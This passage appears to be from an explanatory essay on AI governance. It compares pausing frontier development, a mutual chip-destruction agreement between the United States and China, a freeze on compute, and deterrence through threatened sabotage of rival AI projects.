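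Researchers disagree about whether faster progress after a pause is itself more dangerous. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the danger from training more capable models as depending on how far capability advances, not how fast. On that assumption, a single laboratory that restarts with more chips spends less time at each risky stage. Pausing can then lower the total risk even if the laboratory learns nothing about safety in the meantime, as long as the pause starts before month 12.8. If the danger grows faster than the speed does, as Forethought's argument implies, that benefit shrinks, and the pause may instead raise the total risk.

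### Destroying the chips or limiting them

Plan A addresses the growing stock of chips with a threat to destroy them. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them permission to continue. If one side detected a violation, it would withhold permission and destroy the violator's data centres.

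This response is harsher than restarting a race and could be much faster. Forethought accepts the logic but doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the side enforcing the agreement. That side would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots the violator could use to rebuild, and by the late 2030s these might make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests that governments could let AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of a country's economy before anyone had checked it.

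An alternative is to limit the chips themselves. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its compute grows. If a treaty froze both countries' compute, the catch-up time would stay at about a year, and in the main example the agreement could continue indefinitely. Forethought leans towards this approach, in which governments would ban new chip factories and data centres but let capabilities rise slowly through better software. They could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas a government that had already built the chips would be very reluctant to destroy them.

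A freeze on chips has two drawbacks. First, it may be safer to improve AI by adding chips than by changing the software, because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot follow. Second, software research would continue during the freeze, and improved software can leak to secret projects, which then need fewer chips. Governments could slow the leaks by guarding new algorithms closely, but that conflicts with Plan A's policy of publishing research so that each side can see what the other is doing.

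### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They argue that if any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the prospect of sabotage should discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

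Sabotage avoids one weakness of Gan's agreement, because the responding state does not have to join a dangerous race. It could also strengthen a treaty. If discovery left a violator with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter it, and the main example's pause could last until about month 30. This assumes that the rival would act and that its attack would work. A government might hesitate to sabotage a nuclear power's most valuable project, particularly on uncertain evidence.

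The threat also depends on rivals noticing the project in time. Gan cites *Against Racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) for the point that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. If more chips or better algorithms let a state finish in weeks what used to take a year, its rivals have only weeks to discover the project, decide to act and stop it. Without a treaty, they would have no inspectors to help them, and nothing would limit the chips that make the project faster.
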